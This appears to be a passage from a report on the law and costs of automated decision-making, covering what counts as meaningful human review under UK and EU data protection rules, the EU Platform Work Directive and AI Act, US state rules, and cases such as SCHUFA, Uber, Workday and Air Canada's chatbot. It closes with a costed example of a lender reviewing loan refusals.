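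Police forces and other law enforcement bodies have a parallel set of rules. They can withhold the safeguards where, for instance, telling a suspect about a decision would harm an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. They therefore need staff to reconsider every such decision, even though no one has asked for a review.

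### What the regulator found in recruitment

In recruitment, employers can easily misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to an article on the legal site Chambers (A&O Shearman says over 30). It concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the recruitment process.

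Employers' recruitment tools typically analysed written applications or skills tests and scored each candidate's suitability. Employers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and picked the candidates for the next round by hand. The employers considered this meaningful human involvement, but they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all.

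In the report's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates first, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator classes the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a manager clicked the button to reject each candidate.

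Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the tool marks 300 of them red, and a person carefully reads only the applications that score well. The employer thinks it has taken no automated decisions, but it has taken 300. It can fix this by having someone read the 300 applications properly or by giving those 300 candidates the safeguards. The ICO lets employers choose between these, but it doesn't accept human involvement that covers only the candidates who score well.

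It contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores and answers, looks at other material such as CVs, and decides on each candidate. Software may still save that recruiter some time by organising the material, though probably much less than the vendor claimed.

The findings cover only about 30 employers, and nothing suggests that they were a random sample, so they can't show how common the problem is across the economy. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters and has an interest in the subject, but respondents who admit to full automation are unlikely to be exaggerating.

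### The EU: when a score is itself the decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least provide human intervention and let the person give their view and contest the decision.

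The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit information. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. The company gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

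Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The judges considered each condition of Article 22. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. Its effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. The judges concluded that the score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

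The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method to OQ, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know the method.

For SCHUFA, this meant that scoring of this kind is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody objects. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided an exception. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute covered the use of scores but not their creation.

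A company that sells scores may therefore have to employ its own reviewers, even though it never deals with the loan application. A deployer can test its own position by counting how many people who scored below the threshold were approved anyway. If only two in a thousand were, it will be hard to argue that the score only supports a human decision. But the CJEU set no percentage, and a low figure might also mean that the score is accurate and careful reviewers keep confirming it. A low figure is therefore a reason to check how long reviewers spend on each file and what else they read.

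UK courts may take account of the judgment but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU made it after Brexit. UK lenders can therefore treat it as a warning about how a judge might see a purchased score.

An EU lender that wants to refuse loans automatically also has to decide which exception to rely on. The contract exception covers only decisions that are *necessary* for the contract, and a bank could always pay someone to read the application. The lender could argue that it can't handle the volume or reply instantly without software, which is more convincing for a website with 100,000 applicants than for a small bank with 500.

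The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a campaign group that opposes the proposal, the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states seemed reluctant and that a draft of their first compromise text left the change out. Deployers should budget for Article 22 as it stands.

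### EU duties to employ enough people

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains the closest thing to a staffing rule. It covers companies, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms, that use automated monitoring or decision systems to organise paid work through an app or website. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees and applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

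Under Article 10 of the directive, platforms must have "sufficient human resources" to oversee individual decisions and evaluate their effects. Reviewers need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. This protection matters because reversing many decisions costs the employer money, at least in the short run. The directive sets no ratio of reviewers to workers, so national regulators and courts will decide what counts as "sufficient". They could reasonably ask a platform for its caseload figures.

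A person, rather than software, must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Reviewing an automated decision after it takes effect is not enough in these cases.

The directive's definition of an automated decision system includes software that only supports decisions, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by calling its tool decision support. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that such a system took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person who can discuss it with them. For more serious decisions, including account closures and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

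A second time limit applies if a decision has infringed the worker's rights. The platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". Read literally, the two weeks run from the platform's decision rather than from the worker's complaint. If a driver's account closes on the 1st and the driver asks for a review on the 10th, a reply on the 24th would meet the deadline for replies but miss the one for corrections. National laws may settle the point differently. Until they do, a platform would be wise to have enough staff to complete reviews within a few days.

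Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

The EU's AI Act sets broader and later duties. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, managing workers and assessing an individual's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

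Neither article requires a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For a recruitment or credit tool, the deployer must name competent overseers and decide how many it needs. One trained manager could in theory satisfy Article 26 for a small tool, but this would not satisfy the GDPR if the tool made significant decisions on its own, so an EU deployer needs to check both laws.

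These duties were due to apply to recruitment and credit tools from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for recruitment and credit tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and member states agreed on one in May 2026 after an earlier attempt failed, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. The agreement included a fixed date for the duty to inform people, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to the same tools today.

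### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the duties differ by state and industry. California comes closest. Its privacy regulator finished rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the British one.

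In California, a business that automates a decision must tell people in advance and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. British businesses face much the same choice, but a Californian opt-out means handling the case by another process from the start, which may take longer than reviewing a finished decision. The rules don't apply to many lenders' loan data, because California's privacy law exempts information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

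California's legislators have also tried to stop employers from firing people based solely on software output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, in October 2025, and legislators took up the issue again in 2026. An employer with staff in the state should check the current law before letting software decide a dismissal.

Health insurance has the strictest rules. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse treatment as not medically necessary. The law also requires insurers to answer routine requests within five working days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually.

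In states that require a doctor to decide any refusal, an insurer can still let software approve claims. Because the insurer must pay for the doctor's time, a refusal costs more than an approval, which gives the insurer a small financial reason to approve borderline treatment. It also gives the insurer a reason to hurry the doctors, and the law does little to prevent that if it sets no minimum time for each decision.

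### Duties, staff and deadlines

The table leaves out fines and compensation. The one-month limit for replies under the UK and EU data protection rules is the general limit for requests from individuals.

| Duty | Staff needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK: human involvement, if the deployer chooses it | A reviewer for every case | Before the decision takes effect |
| UK: safeguards for automated decisions | Someone to maintain the explanations, and reviewers for every request | One month, or up to three for complex or multiple requests |
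| UK: significant decisions relying on recognised legitimate interest | A reviewer for every case | Before the decision takes effect |
| UK police: decisions with safeguards withheld | A reviewer for every withheld case | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| EU: Article 22 GDPR, contract or consent exception | Reviewers for every request | One month, or up to three |
| EU platforms: suspending or closing accounts | A person to take every decision | National law due by 2 December 2026 |
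| EU platforms: requests for review | Contact persons, and reviewers with power to override | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act: high-risk recruitment and credit tools | Trained overseers, in numbers the deployer decides | From 2 December 2027 |
| California: privacy rules | A reviewer for every case, or staff for opt-outs or appeals | From 1 January 2027 |
| California: medical refusals by health insurers | A doctor or other qualified professional for every refusal | Five working days, or 72 hours if urgent |

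A deployer that operates in several countries could apply the strictest rule everywhere. This is simple to manage but means paying for human involvement where the law requires only safeguards. Sorting decisions by the person's location is cheaper and works as long as the software reliably records where each person lives.

### The lender's refusals

The invented lender operates only in the UK, so Articles 22A to 22D apply. Its tool refuses 30,000 applications a year without anyone at the lender seeing them first. Each refusal is based on an evaluation of the applicant, and the regulator gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect. All 30,000 refusals are therefore automated decisions, and every refused applicant is entitled to the four safeguards.

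The lender should then check two things that could remove that choice. If the tool reads bank transactions, some may reveal health or other special category data, and the lender would have to remove those transactions or meet the extra conditions. The lender must also avoid relying on recognised legitimate interest. This example assumes that the lender passes both checks.

An organisation that refuses 30,000 applicants a year and opts for safeguards instead of reviewing every file must still explain every refusal. Each 1% of refused applicants who ask for a review adds 300 cases a year, or an average of 25 a month. Requests won't arrive evenly, and a newspaper story about unfair refusals could bring in several months' worth at once, all due for an answer within a month.

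The lender could also split the refusals, for instance by sending reviewers the 10,000 closest to the threshold, where a second opinion is most likely to change the result. The other 20,000 would still be automated decisions. This is lawful as long as the lender knows which refusals were reviewed and sends the right letter to each applicant. It would be better to include the same explanation and offer of a review in both letters, because a refusal among the 10,000 would still count as an automated decision if the reviewer only glanced at the file.

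The lender probably also owes the safeguards to applicants in the other 90,000 cases, which it approves automatically. An automatic approval creates a loan contract, which is a legal effect. Article 22A does not require that effect to be *adverse*, although Parliament's rules for the police do. Some approved applicants may object to the amount or the interest rate, and the approval letter should explain how to do so.

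## What an organisation risks when the tool is treated as the decision-maker

Suppose the invented lender sent its 30,000 refusals with no explanation or offer of review, and answered complaints by writing that the computer had decided. It would be admitting that the refusals were automated decisions and that it therefore owed every applicant the safeguards it had left out. Organisations have tried versions of this answer in disputes over data protection, discrimination, insurance cover, customer information and tax. Courts and regulators have mostly held the organisation responsible, although several of the largest cases are unfinished. But in an Australian tax case, a public body won because its computer-generated letter didn't count as a decision.

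### Uber and Ola: proving that the review was real

Uber's drivers get their passengers through its app, so a driver who loses the account loses the income at once. Uber notified a group of drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the case, nobody at Uber had contacted them personally or heard their side. The drivers invoked the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions and asked for the data and reasoning behind the closures. Uber replied that its staff had taken part in the decisions.

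Uber told the Amsterdam district court that its software only signalled possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the court believed Uber and accepted this process as meaningful human intervention, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

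On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples of staff contacting a driver after the first warning and then using the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to TaxiPoint, a trade news site. Barristers at Fountain Court Chambers point out that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated.

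Uber's process had not changed between the two hearings. The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers did, not just a description of the procedure. Having two people agree on each case resembles the four-eyes principle that the EDPS recommends, but a company could spend a lot on it and still lose in court if it kept no record of what those people read and why they agreed.

The court ruled on two linked cases the same day, one about access requests from six Uber drivers and the other about three drivers for its rival Ola Cabs. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, explains what the companies had to disclose. The drivers had asked about the software that matched them with passengers, set fares and scored their likelihood of fraud. The court granted most of the requests and refused one driver's. A company must give the factors it took into account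 and their weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Trade secrets could justify withholding some information but not all of it.

The judges also held that this right applies only to decisions that are solely automated. Metikoš disagrees, and notes that Austria's regulator took the wider view in 2020. The narrow reading gives companies a motive to claim that a person was involved, since they don't have to explain the decision if the claim succeeds.

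After Uber lost the case, the district court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the appeal court's order to explain its dismissal of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. This is according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The investigation followed a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator led it, working with its French counterpart, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Uber had already been fined €10 million over information for drivers and €290 million over data transfers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's notice, attributes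 the latest fine to a complete absence of human intervention when the company suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or removed them for low ratings.

Uber disputes this and has said it will appeal. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber called the fraud suspensions brief and denied ever automating a permanent removal. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and the rest of the 2018 to 2022 period under investigation. The regulator calculated the fine from Uber's 2025 turnover, so a company cannot assume that few victims will mean a small fine.

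### Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Workday is an American company whose software collects and screens job applications for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, according to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). He sued Workday, mainly arguing disparate impact, which means that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

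Workday replied that it sells software and isn't an employer. But the American statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the case, ruled in July 2024 that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday an agent, because its customers had handed over part of the traditional job of choosing staff. She rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, and found that he hadn't adequately alleged intentional discrimination. She also restated an older rule that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating work such as hiring to a third party.

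In 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release from the claimants' lawyers (Wiggins Childs, *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*, 2026). On 6 March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026).

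In June Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday had wanted its liability to depend on its customers' liability. Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring. She dismissed one claimant's race claim and struck out the theory that Workday was liable for screening its own job applicants, because she had not given permission to add either.

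These rulings concern what the claimants may argue. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates, and Workday denies it. The company told HR Dive that its products focus on human decision-making and that it doesn't train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability.

A vendor's test results may be hard for anyone else to obtain. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which made it legally privileged (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). An employer that relies on its vendor's assurances could have no test results to show in court, so it should run its own tests or get a contractual right to the vendor's.

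### UnitedHealth: a promise that clinicians decide

An organisation can also take on a duty of human review by promising it. UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, faces a class action over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died filed the suit in Minnesota in November 2023. One was Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The complaint alleges that the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days and that his family paid for his care until he died the following year.

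The claimants allege that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. Applying that limit to each patient would leave staff almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. The claimants also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of the refusals they appealed against were reversed. Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

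UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, and a court can examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on what treatment each patient needed. No court seems to have decided since then whether the allegations are true. Cigna, another insurer, is also defending claims over how its doctors signed off refusals.

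The lender should therefore check its loan terms, privacy notice and complaint letters for sentences such as "our underwriters consider every application". Removing a sentence that is no longer true takes an afternoon, whereas keeping the promise means paying for 30,000 reviews a year. Pressure on staff can also undermine the reviews that the lender does pay for. A reviewer who expects a warning for each override will tend to agree with the tool, and the lender will have spent £50,000 a year on approvals with little scrutiny behind them. The new EU rules on platform work forbid companies to punish reviewers for overrides, but most lenders and insurers have no equivalent rule.

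### Air Canada: answering for a chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

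Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he found that Air Canada had been negligent in letting the chatbot give wrong information, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

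The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal little evidence about its terms, so a better-prepared company might do better. Still, the principle isn't surprising, since a company is responsible for a misprint in its brochure and software on its website is not much different.

The lender would face the same problem if automated letters falsely told up to 30,000 refused applicants that an underwriter had considered their cases. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine businesses up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

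### Pintarich: when a letter is not a decision

Public bodies can act only within the powers that legislation gives them, so courts sometimes have to decide whether an official has exercised a power at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the court's answer favoured the public body.

Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) more than A$1 million in tax and interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. According to the letter, Pintarich could settle the debt, including the interest, by paying about A$839,000 by the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid. The ATO then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest. Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive it.

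The Full Federal Court ruled against him by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The officer had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so the letter did not record a decision. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, warned that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their work. Someone who receives an official letter can't know what the person behind it was thinking. The High Court refused to hear an appeal, so the majority's reasoning still matters wherever no statute deals with the point.

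Pintarich's case involved an officer who used a template badly, and it did not settle the legal status of decisions a system makes by itself. Taken literally, the majority's test would also cause problems for agencies. If nobody thought about a claimant's case, a refusal of benefits might not be a decision either, and the claimant could argue that the agency had never dealt with the claim. Many Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's output as a senior official's decision. Such a clause gives the output legal force, but it would not have solved Robodebt's legal problem, because it can't make an unlawful rule lawful.

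The case is unlikely to help a private lender in the UK much. Under English contract law, a letter generally means what a reasonable reader would understand it to mean, so a customer who accepts an automated loan offer at the wrong rate may well have a binding contract unless the mistake was obvious. The UK GDPR rules on automated decisions are meant for cases in which no person took part.

### Blaming the tool, the vendor or the reviewer

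A claim against the software fails, because software owns nothing and cannot be a party to a case. The duties fall on the organisation that chose the tool, set the pass mark and sent the letter.

An organisation may be able to shift part of the liability to its vendor. Under the UK GDPR, a person can claim compensation from any organisation responsible for the damage, and an organisation that has paid in full can recover a share from the others. To avoid liability, an organisation must prove that it was not in any way responsible, which is hard for a deployer that decided how to use the tool. If the vendor only processes data on the deployer's instructions, the regulator can fine the deployer for failing to supervise it, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths. The deployer has a better case if the vendor went against its instructions,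 for instance by changing the model without notice. The SCHUFA judgment also put duties on a company that sold scores, but it did not free the banks that used them from their own duties.

Workday's case supports the same conclusion. If the claimants win, the vendor will be liable as the employers' agent, but the employers may still be liable too. Claimants could then sue the vendor, which usually has more money, as well as the employer.

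An organisation cannot escape responsibility by blaming a reviewer who did nothing, as Uber found, and it usually cannot do so by blaming a careless one, because an employer answers for its staff's work. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, regards reviewers as agents of the organisation, which should set their qualifications and assess their performance. In her view, the GDPR itself imposes no such quality standard.

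Genuine human review can be a good defence. Shoosmiths describes what persuaded an Austrian court that a system was not solely automated. Advisers were trained to make an independent assessment, routinely scrutinised and recorded the results, and discussed outcomes with the people affected. Independent review was available, and the organisation moderated its decisions. Nearly all of this takes staff time, which is the expense a nominal reviewer is supposed to save.

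A cynical manager might still risk using a nominal reviewer. As Levitina points out, an organisation that classes its decisions as human may not tell people that software was involved, in which case they won't know to complain about it. Enforcement is also slow. The French drivers complained in 2020, the fine came six years later, and an appeal will take longer. The manager may have left by then, as in Michigan, so the board or the compliance department has to weigh the risk.

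### Fines

A breach of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK maximum is £17.5 million or 4%. Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its turnover, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), so it was a little under half the maximum.

Few organisations will receive a fine on that scale. In 2022 the ICO fined Easylife, a catalogue retailer, £1.35 million for profiling customers by their likely health conditions without consent, then agreed the following year to reduce the fine to £250,000. Sterling notes that European fines on large technology companies often shrink or disappear on appeal.

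Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing in its duties, which include assigning competent people to oversee a high-risk system. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts. These duties don't apply to recruitment and credit tools until 2 December 2027. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own brand on it, takes on the builder's heavier duties.

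One Dutch case is not enough to calculate the expected fine for the invented lender. For scale, a company with a turnover of £50 million would owe £925,000 if it were fined the same percentage of turnover as Uber. A small lender that found its own mistake, reported it and compensated people would probably pay far less, or receive only a reprimand.

### Vendor indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover certain losses of the other party. Software vendors commonly indemnify customers against claims that the product infringes someone's copyright or patent. They are much less willing to cover the consequences of decisions customers make with the product, and they often cap their total liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If the lender's vendor charged £100,000 a year and had such a cap, it would cover at most £100,000 of a £1 million loss.

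The lender can ask for a higher cap, and a court can strike out an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, although judges are reluctant to rewrite bargains between businesses. An indemnity is also worth only what the vendor can pay. If a fault in the tool costs 50 lenders £1 million each, the vendor faces claims of £50 million in the same year. A small software firm would become insolvent long before paying them all.

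The indemnity may be worth less to the lender than notice before the vendor changes the model, access to test results and decision logs, and help tracing affected customers. The lender needs that information and help to find and correct a fault, whoever pays for it.

Insurance has a similar weakness. A liability or professional indemnity policy that doesn't mention AI may cover a claim over an automated refusal, depending on its wording, but insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies including directors' and professional liability. It would exclude claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

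A credit score isn't generative AI, so the Verisk wording shouldn't affect the lender's tool. The Berkley wording might, if its definition of AI includes ordinary statistical models. A lender whose website advertises "AI-powered decisions" would find it harder to argue that the definition doesn't apply. The lender should ask its broker about this before renewal. Since 2025, some insurers in the Lloyd's of London market have also sold specific cover for AI tools that perform worse than expected.

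Even a policy without an exclusion often doesn't cover fines, faults that the firm already knew about, or the cost of correcting its own work, which for the lender would include reopening old refusals. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, forbids firms to insure against its penalties. Many policies also treat claims with a common cause as a single claim. The lender would then pay one excess for 1,800 complaints, but the insurer would pay no more than the limit for one claim.

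Insurers ask about controls before they quote. If a lender says that staff review all loan refusals, when staff only click through them, the insurer has a reason to reduce its payment on a claim or, if the statement was deliberate or reckless, to cancel the policy and pay nothing.

### One fault, many claims

A faulty software rule, like Michigan's, makes the same mistake in every case it affects, so the results are consistent and nobody notices anything odd. If 20 underwriters decided the lender's applications instead, one might misunderstand the income of self-employed applicants while the others got it right, and colleagues could notice the difference.

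Software also makes it easier for people to sue together. A group claim generally needs a question that a court can answer once for everybody. If one model scores everyone, that question can be how the model works, whereas a lawyer challenging 20 underwriters who use their own judgement has to examine what each of them did. Lin used this reasoning in 2025 when she allowed the age claim against Workday to go forward as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she considered common evidence enough to settle whether the system disadvantaged applicants over 40, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. The group could include hundreds of millions of people, which Workday raised as a difficulty. Workday can still argue after the exchange of evidence that the applicants' situations are too different for a group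 claim.

A Dutch foundation has begun a collective claim against Uber on behalf of everybody who has driven at least one trip for it in any of seven European countries since December 2020. The foundation alleges that Uber's software sets pay and allocates trips without human involvement. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract of the writ, consultants found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch data set earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% lost an average of £5,337. The claimant commissioned these preliminary estimates, which are based on data that drivers had requested. Those drivers may not be typical, and no court has tested the figures.

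The claim covers much more than the account closures that led to the fine. If a court accepted it, almost every driver could be owed something, because the same software processed almost every driver's pay.

Group claims are harder to bring in the UK. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the Supreme Court stopped a data protection claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users, because the law then in force required proof of damage to each person. Applicants refused by a lender would probably face similar obstacles to a group claim. They can complain individually, or the FCA can require the lender to find and compensate customers it has harmed.

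### The lender's loss

In this example, the lender wrongly refuses 1,800 applicants a year, who lose an assumed average of £600 each. Someone who has to borrow £5,000 over three years at 17% instead of 10%, for instance, pays about £600 more in interest. Some applicants will find an equally cheap loan the next day and lose nothing, while others will lose a car or a deposit.

The lender doesn't know which refusals are wrong, so it has to reopen all 30,000 to find the 1,800. Each review takes an assumed 15 minutes, longer than a routine check, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the applicant's circumstances at the time and record a new result. In total, that is 7,500 hours at £50 an hour.

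| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 1,800 × £600 | £1,080,000 |
| Reopening the refusals | 7,500 hours × £50 | £375,000 |
| Total for one year's refusals | | £1,455,000 |
| Total if the fault lasts three years | 3 × £1,455,000 | £4,365,000 |

Fines, lawyers and lost business would come on top. Each month that the fault goes unnoticed adds about £121,000.

The £1.08 million compensation figure is close to a maximum. A refusal that was wrong under the lender's own policy isn't automatically unlawful, because lenders have no general duty to lend. An applicant needs a legal ground, such as missing safeguards, inaccurate data or discrimination, and must usually show that the breach caused the loss. If applicants contested refusals at Michigan's rate, about 130 would do so, and paying only them £600 each would cost the lender about £78,000. The lender is likely to pay the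 full amount only if the regulator requires it to trace everyone affected, or it chooses to.

Reviewing every refusal beforehand costs £250,000 a year at ten minutes a file. If the reviewers caught every mistake, the spending would pay for itself when the annual chance of the full £1.455 million bill was above about 17%. If they caught half, the lender would still owe £540,000 in compensation after a bad year, and the break-even chance would rise to about 27%, provided the regulator accepted the earlier reviews and didn't make the lender reopen the files. A lender that puts the risk below this could reasonably prefer the safeguards and regular sampling, as long as it keeps to the law and holds money in reserve.

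Good records reduce the cost of correcting wrong refusals. If the lender can trace them to one rule, and its logs show that the rule affected 6,000 applicants, staff need to reopen only those files, which costs £75,000 instead of £375,000. Without such logs, the 7,500 hours of work would keep seven and a half reviewers busy for a year. If a regulator wanted it done in three months, the lender would need 30 reviewers.

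## How long a real review takes and what it catches

Reopening a year's refusals would cost the lender £375,000 if reviewers spent 15 minutes on each file, and £500,000 if they spent 20. A team that notices half of the 1,800 wrong refusals corrects 900, while one that notices a tenth corrects 180 for the same pay.

Managers often start from the number of reviewers they can afford. If the lender hires one person to check all 30,000 refusals before they take effect, that person has 1,000 review hours a year, or two minutes per applicant.

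### The steps of a review

A reviewer at the lender starts by reading the file: the application form, the credit report and the bank statements. The reviewer then judges whether the lender's policy allows the loan, and only afterwards looks at the tool's output. If the two disagree, the factors behind the score may explain why. If the file lacks a deciding fact, such as whether a drop in income came from unpaid leave or a lost job, the reviewer rings the applicant or asks for a payslip. Finally, the reviewer decides and writes down the reasons in enough detail for a stranger to follow. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

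| Step | Average minutes per file |
|---|---|
| Read the file | 5 |
| Form a view | 2 |
| Compare it with the tool's output | 1 |
| Seek missing facts | 3 |
| Decide | 1 |
| Record the reasons | 3 |
| Total | 15 |

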